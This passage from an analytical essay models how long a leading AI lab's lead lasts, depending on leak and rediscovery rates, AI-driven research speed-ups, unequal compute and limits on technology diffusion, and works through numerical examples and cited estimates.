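Faster research speeds up a rival's rediscovery of the leader's secrets only if the number of ideas within reach grows more slowly than the rate at which the rival can try them. Suppose a rival tries ten of the 240 ideas within its reach each month. It then has a 1 in 24 chance each month of trying any particular secret of the leader's. If better AI lets it try 100 ideas a month, the chance rises tenfold. But if better AI also brings ten times as many ideas within reach, the rival is trying 100 out of 2,400, and the chance is 1 in 24 again.

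Even a large cut in leaks takes time to lengthen a lead. Gan calculates how long a follower six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing. Halving the leak rate raises that time from 12 months to only 14.9 months, because the calculation starts from the existing gap. The doubling in the table above happens only after the leader has had years to build up more secrets.

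### Only the leader speeds up

The examples above assume that every lab gets the same speed-up. Suppose instead that only the leader's research becomes ten times faster. If seven of its ten monthly ideas used to come from the field as a whole, and it found and withheld the other three, it now withholds 30 ideas a month and still gets seven from the field. The gap eventually reaches 360 ideas, as before, but the leader gains only 37 ideas a month, so its lead is 9.7 months. If people also stop leaking, the lead is 19.5 months. Rediscovery can't shorten these leads much, because the follower's research is no faster than before.

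A smaller research advantage lengthens the lead much less. If the leader's own research doubles in speed, the lead rises from 3.6 months to 5.5. A doubling may be closer to the situation in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

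Parker Whitfill points out that if an AI system speeds up the leader's research, selling that system may speed up the follower's research too. In the simple model, the follower gets the same speed-up if the leader sells the system, and the leader keeps its 9.7-month lead if it uses the system only internally.

### A changing private share and secrets on both sides

Keeping more models and methods inside the lab would also raise *s*. If the leader withheld 60% of its ideas instead of 30%, its lead would double, just as it would if the leak rate were halved. But withholding more would also lose the lab sales.

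*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that models trained on small budgets will catch up, though it concedes that secret methods could greatly slow this. It argues that they will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely. In the simple model, by contrast, the gap grows by three ideas a month forever if nothing leaks, no matter how much the rest of the field publishes.

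The simple model also can't explain why labs overtake each other, because its follower has no secrets. Suppose the follower finds two ideas a month that it keeps private, and these leak to the leader at the same rate as the leader's ideas leak to the follower. The leader then has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower has 24 that the leader lacks, so the leader is ahead by 12 ideas, or one month of progress for either lab. If the follower starts finding four private ideas a month, it eventually takes the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, which fits this version better than the simple model.

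### Unequal compute

Differences in compute have a similar effect, because a lab with fewer chips makes fewer discoveries of its own. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the gap settles at:

(leader's speed − follower's own speed) / leak rate

In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. With a leak rate of 10.6%, that gives a lead of about eight months. A follower whose research ran at half the leader's pace would be less than five months behind, and one that matched the leader's pace would eventually catch up.

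Compute also affects how long a lead lasts if the leader stops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The catch-up estimate is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Those sources run out as the gap closes, and the follower has to do the remaining research itself. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader, and no help from leaks, would close the same six-month gap in only 4.4 months.

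A leader can therefore pause for longer than its measured lead suggests if its follower depends on leaks. But the AI Futures Project's figures are judgements about two countries, so they are weak evidence of how long Anthropic could pause before OpenAI passed it.

### When the gap is too wide to close

The simple model assumes that the follower can absorb the same fraction of the gap however wide it becomes. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, tested that assumption by comparing two versions of the Nelson and Phelps model on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. In the original version, every follower ends up growing as fast as the leader. In the alternative, a follower that is too far behind has trouble using the leader's technology and can keep falling further behind indefinitely.

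The data supported the alternative. Benhabib and Spiegel identified 27 countries whose people had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with productivity growth in the United States. Over the next 35 years, 22 of them fell further behind.

The two versions give very different results for AI labs. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate RAND cites, and *s* stays at 0.3 and *k* at a twelfth, the lead in the original version is 3.1 months at today's pace. After a tenfold speed-up, the lead drops to 0.3 months and recovers only to 1.6, because each leak gives a distant follower a bigger percentage boost.

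In the alternative version, leaks can improve the follower's methods by at most 8.3% a month. The leader's private progress is worth about 2.7% a month today, so the follower can keep up. If research became ten times faster, that figure would rise to 27%, and the follower would fall further behind every month. The follower can no longer keep up once research is more than about three times faster than today.

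Faster rediscovery could also let the follower keep up again, if it has enough compute to use what it finds. If people stopped leaking but rediscovery, the other half of the leak, became ten times faster, the limit would rise from 8.3% to 42% a month.
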